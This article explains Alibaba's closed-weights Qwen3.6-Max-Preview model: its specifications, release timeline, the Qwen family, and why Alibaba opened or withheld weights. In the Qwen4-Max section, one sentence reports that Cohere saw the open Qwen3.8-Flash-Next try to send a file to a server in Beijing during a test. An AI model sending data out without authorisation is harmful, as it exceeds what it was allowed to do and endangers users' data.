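# Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Alibaba's closed-weights flagship model of April 2026

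## What Qwen3.6-Max-Preview was

Qwen3.6-Max-Preview was a large language model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba announced it on 20 April 2026 as an early version of its next flagship, meaning its most capable general-purpose model, and withdrew it that autumn. The model accepted and produced text, and Alibaba promoted it mainly for programming. Nobody outside the company could download the model. It ran only on Alibaba's servers, and customers sent requests to it directly or through a reseller.

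Qwen, in full Tongyi Qianwen, is a series of models from the Qwen Team at Alibaba Group. *Key Concepts*, a page of Qwen's documentation, distinguishes proprietary models from open-weight ones. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own hardware, examine its inner workings and train it further. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview had closed weights, meaning that Alibaba kept them on its own servers.

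Language models process text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. Qwen's tokenizer, for example, splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization". By the Qwen Team's rule of thumb, a token covers three to four characters of English but fewer than two of Chinese. The model generates one token at a time, and each depends on the ones before it.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account in one request. *Models* (2026), Alibaba Cloud's catalogue of hosted models dated 24 April, lists a window of 256k tokens for Max-Preview. It also equates a million tokens with about 750,000 English words, so the window holds a little under 200,000 words, or roughly two novels. Some resellers write 262K instead, but both figures mean 262,144 tokens (256 × 1,024).

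Max-Preview was also a reasoning model. Such a model works through the problem in text before writing its visible answer, and the pieces of that text are called reasoning tokens. Alibaba calls this process "thinking mode" and recommends it for tasks such as multi-step calculations and debugging.

People could chat with the model on Alibaba's website, Qwen Studio. Software developers mostly wanted the API, which lets a program send requests to a hosted model and receive replies. Alibaba sells API access by the token through Model Studio, known as Bailian in China.

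The improvement that Alibaba advertised most was in agentic coding, in which software around the model carries out the commands it generates, such as opening a file or running a test, and returns the results. The model then produces the next command. This can go on for a long time. *Qwen3.6-Plus*, Alibaba Cloud's launch post for a sister model, describes tests that allowed up to 900 turns on one benchmark and up to three hours on another. Every command and result takes up room in the context window, so long jobs need a large one.

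### The Qwen3.6 family

Alibaba released the Qwen3.6 models over three weeks in April 2026. The first was Qwen3.6-Plus, which the company announced on 2 April in Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Plus to Accelerate Agentic AI Deployment for Enterprises* (2026). Plus was available only as a hosted service, but Alibaba promised in the launch post to release smaller models openly within days. Qwen's release log on GitHub lists Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 16 April and Qwen3.6-27B on 22 April, with the weights on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and ModelScope. Alibaba released Max-Preview between those two dates.

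| Model | Date in 2026 | Access | Input | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 April | Hosted only | Text, images, video | None in the launch post |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16 April | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | Text, images, video | 35 billion, 3 billion active |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 20 April | Hosted only | Text | Undisclosed |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22 April | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | Text, images, video | 27 billion |

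Alibaba's catalogue also includes Qwen3.6-Flash, a faster and cheaper hosted model with a version dated 16 April. *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Flash live (Aliyun official relay)* (2026), from the reseller APIYI, describes Flash as a 35B-A3B model, which would make it a hosted version of the open 35B-A3B model. Alibaba does not link the two in the catalogue.

Max, Plus and Flash are Alibaba's names for its hosted models, from the most capable to the fastest and cheapest. Alibaba recommended Plus for most purposes and reserved Max-Preview for customers who needed "the most powerful reasoning capabilities" and would pay more for them. But Max-Preview could not process images, and its context window was about a quarter of the million tokens that Plus and Flash offered. Another reseller, EmpirioLabs, noted on its page *Qwen3.6 Max Preview* that multimodal input was "not yet enabled", which suggests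 that the reseller expected it to come later.

The two open models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, lists seven API providers for the 35B model in its profile *Qwen3.6 35B A3B*. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-27B-MTP-GGUF* is a repackaged copy of the 27B model that people can run on their own machines, and Unsloth also supplies software for training Qwen3.6 models further. Nobody could do any of this with Max-Preview unless Alibaba shared the weights.

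### Mixture of experts

The name 35B-A3B gives the model's size in parameters, which are, for practical purposes, the same thing as weights. The model has about 35 billion parameters in total, but only about 3 billion are active (hence the A) for any given token.

Qwen3.6-27B is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through all 27 billion parameters. A mixture of experts, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has a large part of its network split into many small blocks called experts, and a component called a router selects a few of them for each token. DeepInfra's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, the hosting company's page for the model, lists 256 experts, of which the router picks eight per token, plus one shared expert that handles every token. The eight can differ from one token to the next. About 9 per cent of the model's parameters, 3 billion out of 35 billion, are active for each token. This share is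 larger than the experts alone would account for because other parts of the network also process every token.

This design lowers running costs, mainly by reducing computation. Generating a token takes roughly as much computation as it would in a model of 3 billion parameters, while all 35 billion remain available to store what the model has learned. The operator still has to keep all 35 billion in memory.

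A mixture of experts therefore has two sizes, its total and active parameter counts, and neither reliably predicts quality. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* reports that a dense model with 27 billion parameters beat an older mixture of experts with 397 billion, 17 billion of them active, on every major coding benchmark the company ran.

Alibaba did not publish Max-Preview's total or active parameter count, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 Max Preview* lists its size as undisclosed. *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* (van Weelie, 2026), published the day after the announcement, gave it 35 billion parameters with 3 billion active. Those numbers belong to the open model released four days earlier, and the article evidently confused the two. OpenRouter, a reseller that passes requests on to the companies that host models, lists "approximately 1 trillion" parameters in its *Qwen3.6 Max Preview*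 without giving a source. That is a believable size for a 2026 flagship, but it is not an Alibaba figure. OpenRouter also calls the model a mixture of experts, which may well be right, though Alibaba did not describe the architecture in its launch post.

### From announcement to withdrawal

Alibaba introduced the model in a short Alibaba Cloud blog post, *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview*, as "an early preview of our next proprietary model". Alibaba describes the API as "coming soon" in one part of the post, but writes a few lines later that customers can already use it. On the day of the announcement, a Monday, the news site CnTechPost reported in *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* that the model was available on both Bailian and Qwen Studio. By 24 April, it was in Alibaba's catalogue for customers in mainland China and international customers.

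Artificial Analysis and EmpirioLabs both date the model's release to 20 April. The reseller APIYI announced it on 27 April, and OpenRouter, another reseller, gives that day as the release date, so some accounts place the launch a week too late.

In May Alibaba replaced it with Qwen3.7-Max, so Max-Preview was the company's newest Max model for six weeks at most. The successor was also a text-only model with closed weights, but it had a context window of a million tokens, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Max-Preview stayed on sale through the summer. An earlier version of the OpenRouter page listed its withdrawal date as 9 October, while EmpirioLabs told its customers that requests would fail after 10 October. The model seems to have remained available after both dates, since OpenRouter now states that no provider has served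 it since 8 November 2026.

### What "preview" meant

"Preview" in the model's name refers to a category in Alibaba Cloud's *Model decommissioning policy*. Preview models exist to try out new capabilities and collect feedback, while the company recommends stable models for production use. Alibaba updates previews more often and can retire them at 14 days' notice, compared with three months for a stable model. In the launch post, it said that Max-Preview was "still under active development" and that it expected later versions to be better.

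In the April catalogue, Plus and Flash each have a second, dated name, such as qwen3.6-plus-2026-04-02, so that customers can request a particular version. Max-Preview has only its undated name, so test results from April and August may come from different weights and not be directly comparable. Alibaba has updated a model without renaming it before. *Model lifecycle and updates* (2026), Alibaba Cloud's log of changes to its hosted models, announces a significantly improved thinking mode for qwen3-max-preview, a model two generations back, in an entry for November 2025. The model's name stayed the same. It is unclear whether Alibaba altered Qwen3.6-Max-Preview in a similar way.

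A preview also implies that a final version will follow, and in other generations one did. Alibaba's log describes qwen3-max as the "official release" after qwen3-max-preview, and OpenRouter lists a Qwen3.8 Max of August 2026 as the general successor to Qwen3.8 Max Preview. But Alibaba seems never to have released a final Qwen3.6-Max. Artificial Analysis recommends Qwen3.7 Max in place of the preview, and OpenRouter advised its customers to move to Qwen3.8 Max. OpenRouter's list of recent Qwen models doesn't include a final Qwen3.6-Max either, though the list goes back only to Qwen3.7-Plus and would miss a release in the first weeks after the preview. Most likely, Alibaba put further work into the next generation and left the preview as the only Max model in the 3.6 family.

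### Evidence about a model that nobody could download

Because Max-Preview's weights are closed, a researcher who doubts a published score can't download the model to repeat the test, as they could with an open model. The available evidence is more indirect, and its value depends on who produced it and what they could observe.

Alibaba's record of releases is solid evidence of which models it opened, which it kept closed, and when, but not of why. The technical documentation is similarly dependable on prices, limits and supported features, because paying customers would soon have found any errors. The evidence Alibaba offered on performance is less dependable. It consists of results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Alibaba knew its own model's settings exactly and could run every test under controlled conditions, but it also chose the tests and the rival models.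 Outsiders could in principle repeat some of the tests through the API, but not QwenWebBench, a test of code for web pages that Alibaba describes as internal.

Independent testers such as Artificial Analysis sent their own questions through the API. This let them test many companies' models with the same procedure and measure things a developer may prefer to leave out, such as how many tokens a model uses per answer. Their results apply to the version Alibaba was serving on the day of the test. They don't show whether the test questions were in the model's training data, since only Alibaba knows what that data contained.

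Users' reports cover work that no benchmark includes, such as a week spent repairing an old, badly organised program. They can reveal a recurring fault but are a poor guide to how common it is, because users choose their own tasks, seldom record their settings, and are more likely to write when a model has delighted or annoyed them.

Outsiders can also try to infer a model's hidden properties from its service. Speed and price give some hint of how much computation the model needs, but a company can set prices for commercial reasons and add hardware to make a model faster, so a parameter count inferred from them remains a guess. All such probing requires a running service. Anyone who kept a copy of the open Qwen3.6 models can still test them, but the Max-Preview service has ended, so answering any question about it that nobody tested before then now requires Alibaba's cooperation.

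## Which Qwen flagships had closed weights, and why

Alibaba had offered closed models under the Max name since at least 2024, although many accounts of Qwen3.6-Max-Preview call it the first Qwen flagship with closed weights and treat it as the point at which Alibaba turned away from open models. The change in April 2026 was to the models below Max. Alibaba released a numbered generation of Qwen without a large open model, apparently for the first time, and closed the Plus tier, whose previous version anyone could download.

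Alibaba and most of the press call a model "open source" when its weights are free to download, even if the training data stay private. The term has that meaning in the statements quoted here.

### The release record

In a 2024 blog post, Qwen introduced Qwen-Max-0428, a model larger than its biggest open release at the time, which had 110 billion parameters. People could use it through a chat demo, Alibaba's app and the API, but could not download it. *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article by Tencent's technology news service on Wallstreetcn, traces the split between open and closed models back to the first generation of Qwen, when the team distinguished a large open model, Qwen-72B, from a large closed one.

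In a press release of 5 February 2025, Alibaba called Qwen2.5-Max its "latest proprietary large language model" (Alibaba, 2025), which implies that there had been others.

| Model | Release | Weights | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed | |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | Open | Largest Qwen3 model at launch |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | More than 1 trillion parameters |
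| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | January 2026 | Closed | Reasoning version of Qwen3-Max |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 16 February 2026 | Open | Alibaba also called it Qwen3.5-Plus |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 April 2026 | Closed | |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 20 April 2026 | Closed | |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Closed | |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | Text-only variant opened on 12 August | 2.4 trillion parameters |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Closed | 2.4 trillion parameters |

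Fortune (2025) covered the launch of the Qwen3 series on 29 April 2025, and The Daily Star's *Alibaba launches its largest AI model* (2025) reported on Qwen3-Max in late September. Product Hunt's *Qwen3*, a page on a site where companies promote new products, gives 21 May as the release date of Qwen3.7-Max. But the page lists each Qwen3.6 model a day or two after its actual release, so 19 or 20 May is more likely.

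Qwen3.5-Max-Preview was also closed, and Qwen's release log has no entry for its weights. Alibaba Cloud called it "the preview of our next-generation flagship model" when announcing that it had entered LM Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Alibaba had released the weights of eight Qwen3.5 models by then, so the announcement came no earlier than 2 March 2026. Counting this preview and Qwen-Max-0428, there were at least five closed Max models before Qwen3.6-Max-Preview.

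The mistake is understandable, because "flagship" has meant both the best model Alibaba sells and the largest model in a new generation's launch. Between April and September 2025, the largest general-purpose Qwen3 model was open, since Qwen3-Max did not yet exist. The Qwen3.5 generation also began with its 397-billion-parameter model, and Alibaba released the weights on the first day. The Max models arrived months later and got less attention, so someone who followed only the launches would have seen one open flagship after another.

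The press has added to the confusion. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter has given three versions of the history. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* correctly describes Qwen3-Max as closed "like Alibaba's other Max models". *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* dates the closed top-tier models from late 2025, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the start of the Max line to January 2025. More recently, the summary attached to Stan's (2026) article *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights* contrasts the closed Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships", but Qwen3.8-Max is the only earlier Max model that had open weights.

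### Closed models that beat the open ones

The older scores also don't support the weaker claim that Max-Preview was the first closed Qwen model to be clearly better than the open ones, although the gap between closed and open models varied a great deal.

In 2024, Alibaba's closed flagship scored only slightly higher than its open 110-billion-parameter model. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Qwen-Max-0428 scored 8.96 and the open model scored 8.88. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena, their ratings were 1186 and 1172. A 14-point lead means that voters would prefer the closed model's answer about 52 per cent of the time.

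*Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* reported that Qwen3-Max at first scored just below the open Qwen3-235B-A22B on the Intelligence Index, a composite score that Artificial Analysis computes from several benchmarks. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max's weights closed even though the model had no advantage on this measure and had over four times as many parameters.

The reasoning version changed that. In Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026), published on 29 January, Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 40 on the index, its preview version scored 32, and the reasoning version of the open Qwen3-235B scored 29. The open model dated from July 2025, so some of the 11-point gap reflects half a year of progress in training methods and would have appeared even if Alibaba had released the newer model's weights. Still, in January 2026, almost three months before Max-Preview, the best Qwen model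 was closed and had a large lead.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking had closed weights but scored lower in the same test than three open-weights models from other Chinese companies. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 each scored 42 points, and Kimi K2.5 scored 47. Developers who wanted the strongest model they could run on private hardware could use one from a competitor, which limited what Alibaba gained by withholding its own.

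### A generation without a large open model

Unlike Qwen3.6, every earlier Qwen generation included an open model near the top of the range for its time. The first generation and Qwen2.5 each had one with 72 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5 had one with 110 billion. Qwen3 reached 480 billion with Qwen3-Coder, a programming model that DeepLearning.AI covered in *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance*, and Qwen3.5 reached 397 billion.

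Alibaba opened two language models in the Qwen3.6 generation, with 35 and 27 billion parameters. Qwen's release log lists no others, and the benchmark section for open Qwen3.6 models on the same page covers only these two. The log is incomplete, since it stops in mid-August 2026 and omits at least one later open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. But DeepLearning.AI also names only the 27B and 35B models as open, and companies that host such models would hardly have missed a large open Qwen3.6. Alibaba therefore probably released no Qwen3.6 model above 35 billion parameters for download. The largest open Qwen3.6 model had less than a tenth as many total parameters as the largest open Qwen3.5 model.

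The later Qwen3.7 was less open than the April releases. The page lists Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 as Qwen's open series, and its log includes no Qwen3.7 model.

However, the loss was smaller than the difference in model size suggests, at least for programming. The small Qwen3.6-27B beat the 397-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's coding tests, so people who relied on open Qwen models for programming still got a better model in April, and one that was much easier to run. They may have lost more on other work, because a model with more parameters usually has room for more factual knowledge, which coding tests measure very little.

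The generation was also short. Alibaba presented Qwen3.6 as an update to Qwen3.5 that "prioritizes stability and real-world utility", and the open 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model was nine weeks old when Max-Preview appeared. Alibaba replaced Max-Preview about a month later. If the company had numbered the April models as part of the Qwen3.5 series, their generation would have included a large open model.

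A change in the Plus tier is harder to explain by numbering. Qwen3.5-Plus, the middle tier of the hosted range, was the 397-billion-parameter model whose weights Alibaba had published, so a customer unhappy with Alibaba's prices or data handling could use the same basic model through another host. Customers of Qwen3.6-Plus, which Alibaba announced 18 days before Max-Preview, did not have that option. The break with the previous generation therefore came with Plus, while Max-Preview continued an existing practice.

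### What Alibaba said about its strategy

Alibaba seems never to have explained publicly why it kept the larger Qwen3.6 models closed. Its nearest thing to a policy statement dates from March 2026, during a crisis in the Qwen team.

Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and one of the main figures behind Alibaba's open models, announced his resignation on X on the night of 3–4 March. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* describes an emergency meeting about 12 hours later, at which Eddie Wu, Alibaba Group's chief executive, addressed Qwen staff. Wu accepted the resignation in an internal message the next day. According to Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, he wrote that Alibaba would "continue to adhere to its open-source model strategy" and try harder to recruit talented people. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO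 reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) adds that Wu set up a group of executives to coordinate resources for model development.

Less than a month later, Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus without releasing its weights. Alibaba's open-source strategy had never covered all its models, so the launch doesn't look like a broken promise. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had come out as a closed model five weeks before Wu's message. Alibaba could keep the promise while opening its small models and selling its large ones. Wu was also addressing worried employees whom Alibaba wanted to keep, so the message is weak evidence about any particular release.

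### Revenue

The most common explanation is that Alibaba wanted more income from its best models. DeepLearning.AI inferred this in *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* from three developments around the same time: the closed weights of Qwen3.6-Plus and the two newest Max models, departures from the Qwen team, and a new charge for Qwen Code, a command-line programming tool. The article cites no statement from Alibaba about its reasons.

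When Alibaba publishes a model's weights, any hosting company can sell access to it without having paid for the training. Competition between hosts then pushes the price towards the cost of running the servers. Several companies were already selling access to the open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With closed weights, every paying customer has to go through Alibaba or a reseller that pays Alibaba.

Qwen was also weak at turning the popularity of its open models into a business, according to analysts who spoke to Yicai Global in March. The models had passed a billion downloads, and other developers had built more than 200,000 variants. Closing the larger models had no obvious effect on this popularity. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reports that Alibaba counted more than 3 billion downloads and over 300,000 variants in August, although the two sets of figures may not cover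 the same websites.

The charge for Qwen Code fits the same explanation. Qwen's own page describes the tool as open source, so customers are presumably paying to use Alibaba's models through it. A programming agent may send hundreds of requests in one job, which makes free access an expensive form of advertising. The charge shows that Alibaba wanted income from programmers, the customers to whom it mainly promoted Max-Preview. It does not by itself show why the company closed any weights, because a developer can charge for a hosted service and also publish the model, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.5-Plus.

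The licences Alibaba wrote later in the year are better evidence. Qwen published the Qwen Community License 1.0 on Hugging Face with an open model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Businesses that sell access to language models, or that offer an assistant for coding or office work, need separate permission from Qwen before they use the model commercially. The licence gives Qoder and QwenWork, both Alibaba products, as examples of such assistants. Companies that use the model only internally, or build it into a product such as a translation tool, do not need permission. The restrictions therefore fall on firms that would compete with Alibaba's own services.

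Alibaba's own licence from late 2026 identifies the business the company wanted to protect much more precisely than any commentator has, though it cannot prove what Alibaba's managers were thinking in April. Closed weights protect that business more completely, because competitors who don't have the weights can't use them in breach of a licence.

The need for revenue still doesn't fully explain Alibaba's decision, since other Chinese developers needed revenue just as much. Moonshot AI, a start-up without a large cloud business to support it, released Kimi K2.6 with open weights the same day Alibaba announced Max-Preview. While Alibaba kept its largest models closed, Moonshot and another Chinese company, Z.ai, took turns having the best open model, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

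### Changes in the Qwen team

Yu Bowen, who led post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant), left on the same day as Lin. Hui Binyuan, the head of Qwen Code, had moved to Meta in January. Because Lin in particular had been identified with Qwen's open releases, it was natural to connect these departures with the closed models that followed.

Reports differ on why Lin resigned. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* points to a reorganisation of the team, struggles over resources and pressure to make money. 杨 (2026), in *传阿里首席科学家周靖人将离职*, a short report on the Chinese news site DoNews, attributes the resignation to a disagreement about splitting up the model team. According to these accounts, the dispute was mainly about organisation and resources. The pressure to make money would indirectly link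 the resignation to the question of weights, but that explanation rests on a commentator's judgement of what "seemed" to have driven Lin out.

Alibaba released Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-Max-Thinking with closed weights before Lin left, so it did not need new leadership to withhold a Max model. The departures could at most help explain why Qwen3.6-Plus was closed, since Alibaba launched it 30 days after the resignation. Training such a model takes longer than 30 days, but a company can decide at the last moment whether to publish the weights.

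Later events weaken the connection further. Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, took over the Qwen team in March and was in charge when the Qwen3.6 models appeared. On 8 June Alibaba made Zhou chief scientist and merged its model units into a new division called Token Foundry, which Wu ran directly, as reported in TMTPost's *据报道，阿里首席科学家周靖人已提交离职申请*. After this reorganisation, Alibaba released the weights of a Max model for the first time. In September, The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* named Dayiheng Liu as the new head of Qwen, and two months later the next Max model was closed again. Alibaba's policy on weights moved in both directions during a year of almost constant reorganisation, and it is hard to attribute either move to a change in personnel.

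### The cost of computing

Computing costs explain the closed weights less well than they first seem to. Training a flagship is expensive, and so is serving it, particularly for long agentic jobs that use many tokens, so Alibaba has good reason to charge for access. It has much less reason to withhold the weights, because publishing them costs comparatively little and every customer who runs the model elsewhere reduces the load on Alibaba's servers. If a chip shortage had been the main difficulty in April, an open release would have eased it.

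Training costs may have indirectly influenced the decision. A company that cannot recover them from hosting fees has to find the money elsewhere in the group. Wu's new committee for coordinating resources suggests that Alibaba's top management was now dealing with the Qwen team's needs. The costs gave Alibaba a reason to care more about revenue, but that reason would have applied whether or not it released the weights.

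The evidence favours revenue as the main motive, though revenue explains the change in the Plus tier better than it explains Max-Preview. Max models normally had closed weights, so Alibaba needed no new reason to keep them closed.

### The opening of Qwen3.8-Max

In July 2026 Alibaba departed from that arrangement. TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reported on 21 July that the company had previewed its next generation and promised to release the weights soon. Alibaba launched the hosted Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and said it would release the weights the following week (Alibaba, 2026). They appeared on 12 August as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B followed two days later.

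In the model card published with the weights, Qwen describes this as the first open release of a "Qwen-Max-class model". Alibaba thus confirmed that every earlier Max model had been closed, including Max-Preview, whose weights had still not been released by then.

Alibaba was also giving away a competitive model. On the version of the Intelligence Index in use that August, Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 and the closed Qwen3.7-Max scored 47, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 60, was the only open model that scored higher than Qwen3.8-Max.

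What people could download was nevertheless less than what Alibaba sold. The main differences were as follows:

| | Open Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Hosted Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text | Text, images, video |
| Thinking mode | Always on | Can be switched off |
| Context window | 262,144 tokens, extensible to about 1 million | 1 million tokens by default |
| Built-in tools from Alibaba | No | Yes |

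The benchmark table on the open model's card has a column for "Qwen3.8-Max" but none under the open model's own name, so it is not certain which of the two Alibaba tested. According to OpenRouter, a new version with further training for coding and agentic work replaced the hosted August version on 5 September, 24 days after the weights came out. Alibaba seems not to have released the weights of the September version.

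Alibaba had released most of the Qwen3 models, and both open Qwen3.6 models, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but it wrote its own, more restrictive licence for the large Qwen3.8 model. According to Wallstreetcn, the licence lets anyone use, alter, host and sell the model, but a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. Companies that sell access to language models or offer AI work assistants also need a separate licence from Qwen once their group's revenue exceeds 50 million dollars over 12 consecutive months.

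eWeek interprets this as a sales strategy, in which the freely licensed 27B model attracts developers and the restrictive licence makes every successful company pay later. The second part goes too far. A bank or a manufacturer could earn billions and run the large model internally without paying Alibaba anything. The companies that do have to negotiate are large hosting firms and makers of competing assistants.

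Size is a more practical obstacle for most users. *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a page by Vercel, which resells access to the model, puts the full weights at about 4.89 terabytes, or roughly two bytes for each of the 2.4 trillion parameters. Running them takes at least two servers with the newest Nvidia or AMD chips, or one if the operator compresses each parameter to four bits. Few organisations have such machines to spare. Most people benefited indirectly from the open release, because it let other hosting companies compete with Alibaba on price and on how well they protect customers' data.

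We can again mostly only infer why Alibaba changed its mind. Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, argues that DeepSeek and other Chinese firms had shown that cheap open models could win market share, and that Alibaba valued influence over the next generation of AI agents more than profits from a closed API. The timing supports a competitive motive. Alibaba made its promise within days of Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3, and published its own weights about two weeks after Moonshot published K3's. With a model as strong as K3 free to download, Alibaba would have had difficulty selling a closed Qwen3.8-Max at a high price.

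### Qwen4-Max and the idea of a one-way shift

Alibaba's policy of opening its flagship models lasted one generation. The company began a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November 2026 and launched it fully five days later, with closed weights. It plans to open smaller Qwen4 models, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). In April, Alibaba had likewise kept its largest model closed and opened smaller ones.

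Qwen4-Max helps test the explanations for the earlier decisions because it closely resembles its open predecessor in some respects. Both have 2.4 trillion total parameters, so Alibaba cannot have closed Qwen4-Max merely because it was too large for outsiders to use. Alibaba also still faced competition from open models. Moonshot had since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, also with open weights, and Alibaba compared Qwen4-Max with it at launch. If a strong open competitor had been enough to make Alibaba release a flagship's weights in August, it should have had the same effect in November.

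Alibaba also lowered its prices. Stan gives $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max cost. A company that closes a model to make money can still set a low price and rely on high sales volume, because no other host can offer the same model for less.

Safety is a possible motive, though it was little discussed in April. At the launch of Qwen4-Max, Alibaba said it had removed training data likely to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks and had trained the model not to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A few weeks earlier, the Canadian AI company Cohere had reported that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. A developer can quickly correct a hosted model but has no control over copies that people have already downloaded. This would be a sensible reason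 to hold back the most capable model, but it is speculation that Alibaba acted on it. The company's plan to open other Qwen4 models suggests that it does not regard open weights as unsafe in general.

Alibaba's mid-sized models have become more open again since the spring, though on stricter terms. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. Qwen describes it as "an early preview of the architecture used in Qwen4", according to Willison, a software developer who writes about language models. Alibaba thus published the new design before it sold the closed flagship. But the model's licence requires hosting companies and makers of work assistants to ask for permission whatever their revenue, while the licence for the much larger Qwen3.8 model exempts those with revenue below 50 million dollars a year.

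DeepLearning.AI described Qwen3.7-Max in May as a continuation of Alibaba's "shift from open to closed models", and three months later called the opening of Qwen3.8-Max a strategic shift in the other direction. Neither description fitted the next release. Since 2024, Alibaba has kept every Max model closed except Qwen3.8-Max, and has opened small models in nearly every generation. Its decisions about the models in between have varied, as have its licences. Max-Preview's closed weights fit the most stable part of this record. Alibaba could still publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, which is less than three weeks old, but it announced the opening of Qwen3.8-Max before that model went on sale and has made no similar announcement for Qwen4-Max.

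## What Alibaba documented about access, price and reasoning

Alibaba explained in some detail how to use Qwen3.6-Max-Preview but said almost nothing about how it built the model. Its documentation covers the limits on each request, the supported features and a setting that let the model reuse its earlier reasoning. Some websites published incorrect specifications, mostly because the specifications belonged to other Qwen models.

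### Limits and features

Most of the specification comes from Alibaba Cloud's catalogue of 24 April. The exact output limit comes from the reseller EmpirioLabs because Alibaba rounds it to 64k.

| Property | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview |
|---|---|
| Input and output | Text only |
| Context window | 262,144 tokens ("256k") |
| Longest answer | 65,536 tokens ("64k") |
| Longest reasoning | 128k tokens |
| Thinking mode | On by default, can be switched off |
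| Function calling | Yes |
| Structured output | Yes |
| Alibaba's built-in tools | No |
| Batch processing | No |

Agents depend on function calling. A developer describes functions to the model, such as one that searches a database, and the model can reply with a request to run one of them. The developer's program then runs the function and returns the result to the model. Structured output ensures that a reply is valid JSON, a format that other programs can read.

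Alibaba also offers tools that run on its own servers, including web search and a code interpreter. The cheaper Plus and Flash supported these tools but Max-Preview did not, so developers who wanted it to search the web had to connect a search service through function calling. Alibaba left Max-Preview out of its Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, so even heavy users paid by the token.

Resellers gave five different figures for the model's context window, between 240,000 and 262,144 tokens, according to ModelCompare, a website that collects their prices and limits. The 256,000 figure comes from reading the "k" in "256k" as 1,000 instead of 1,024. The 245,760 figure was probably the model's input limit. It is 16,384 tokens below the full window of 262,144, and Alibaba Cloud's page for Qwen3.6-Plus lists the same difference between that model's window and its maximum input in thinking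 mode.

Reasoning takes up room in the context window as well. If the model used its full allowance for both reasoning and the answer, only about 64k tokens would be left for the input. Customers could cap reasoning at fewer tokens with the `thinking_budget` parameter. When the model reaches the cap, it stops reasoning and starts its answer. Alibaba Cloud's *深度思考*, a Chinese-language guide to thinking mode, demonstrates this on another model with a cap of 50 tokens, which cuts the reasoning off mid-sentence.

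The guide also shows that thinking mode was on by default in Max-Preview but off in the older Qwen3-Max. Alibaba charges for reasoning at the output price, so a customer who moved from Qwen3-Max to Max-Preview without changing any settings would have started paying for reasoning on every request.

Max-Preview's interfaces were compatible with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so software written for either company's models needed few changes to use it. The sample program in Alibaba Cloud's launch post uses OpenAI's Python library with a different server address, access key and model name.

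Alibaba offered less flexibility about where it processed data. The April catalogue lists Max-Preview for mainland China and for the International and Global services, but not for the services that keep all computing within the United States or the European Union. Alibaba Cloud's *Context cache* describes Global as storing data in Virginia or Frankfurt but processing it anywhere in the world. A company that had to process data inside the US or the EU therefore could not use the model through Alibaba.

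### When the API opened

The launch post's contradiction about the API also appeared in press coverage. CnTechPost, citing Alibaba, reported that the model was already on Bailian, but Zhitong Finance's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview version* (2026), published the same day, described the API as forthcoming and only Qwen Studio as open.

The model was in Alibaba's catalogue by 24 April, so the API must have opened between 20 and 24 April. It may well have worked on 20 April, but the evidence does not establish the exact date.

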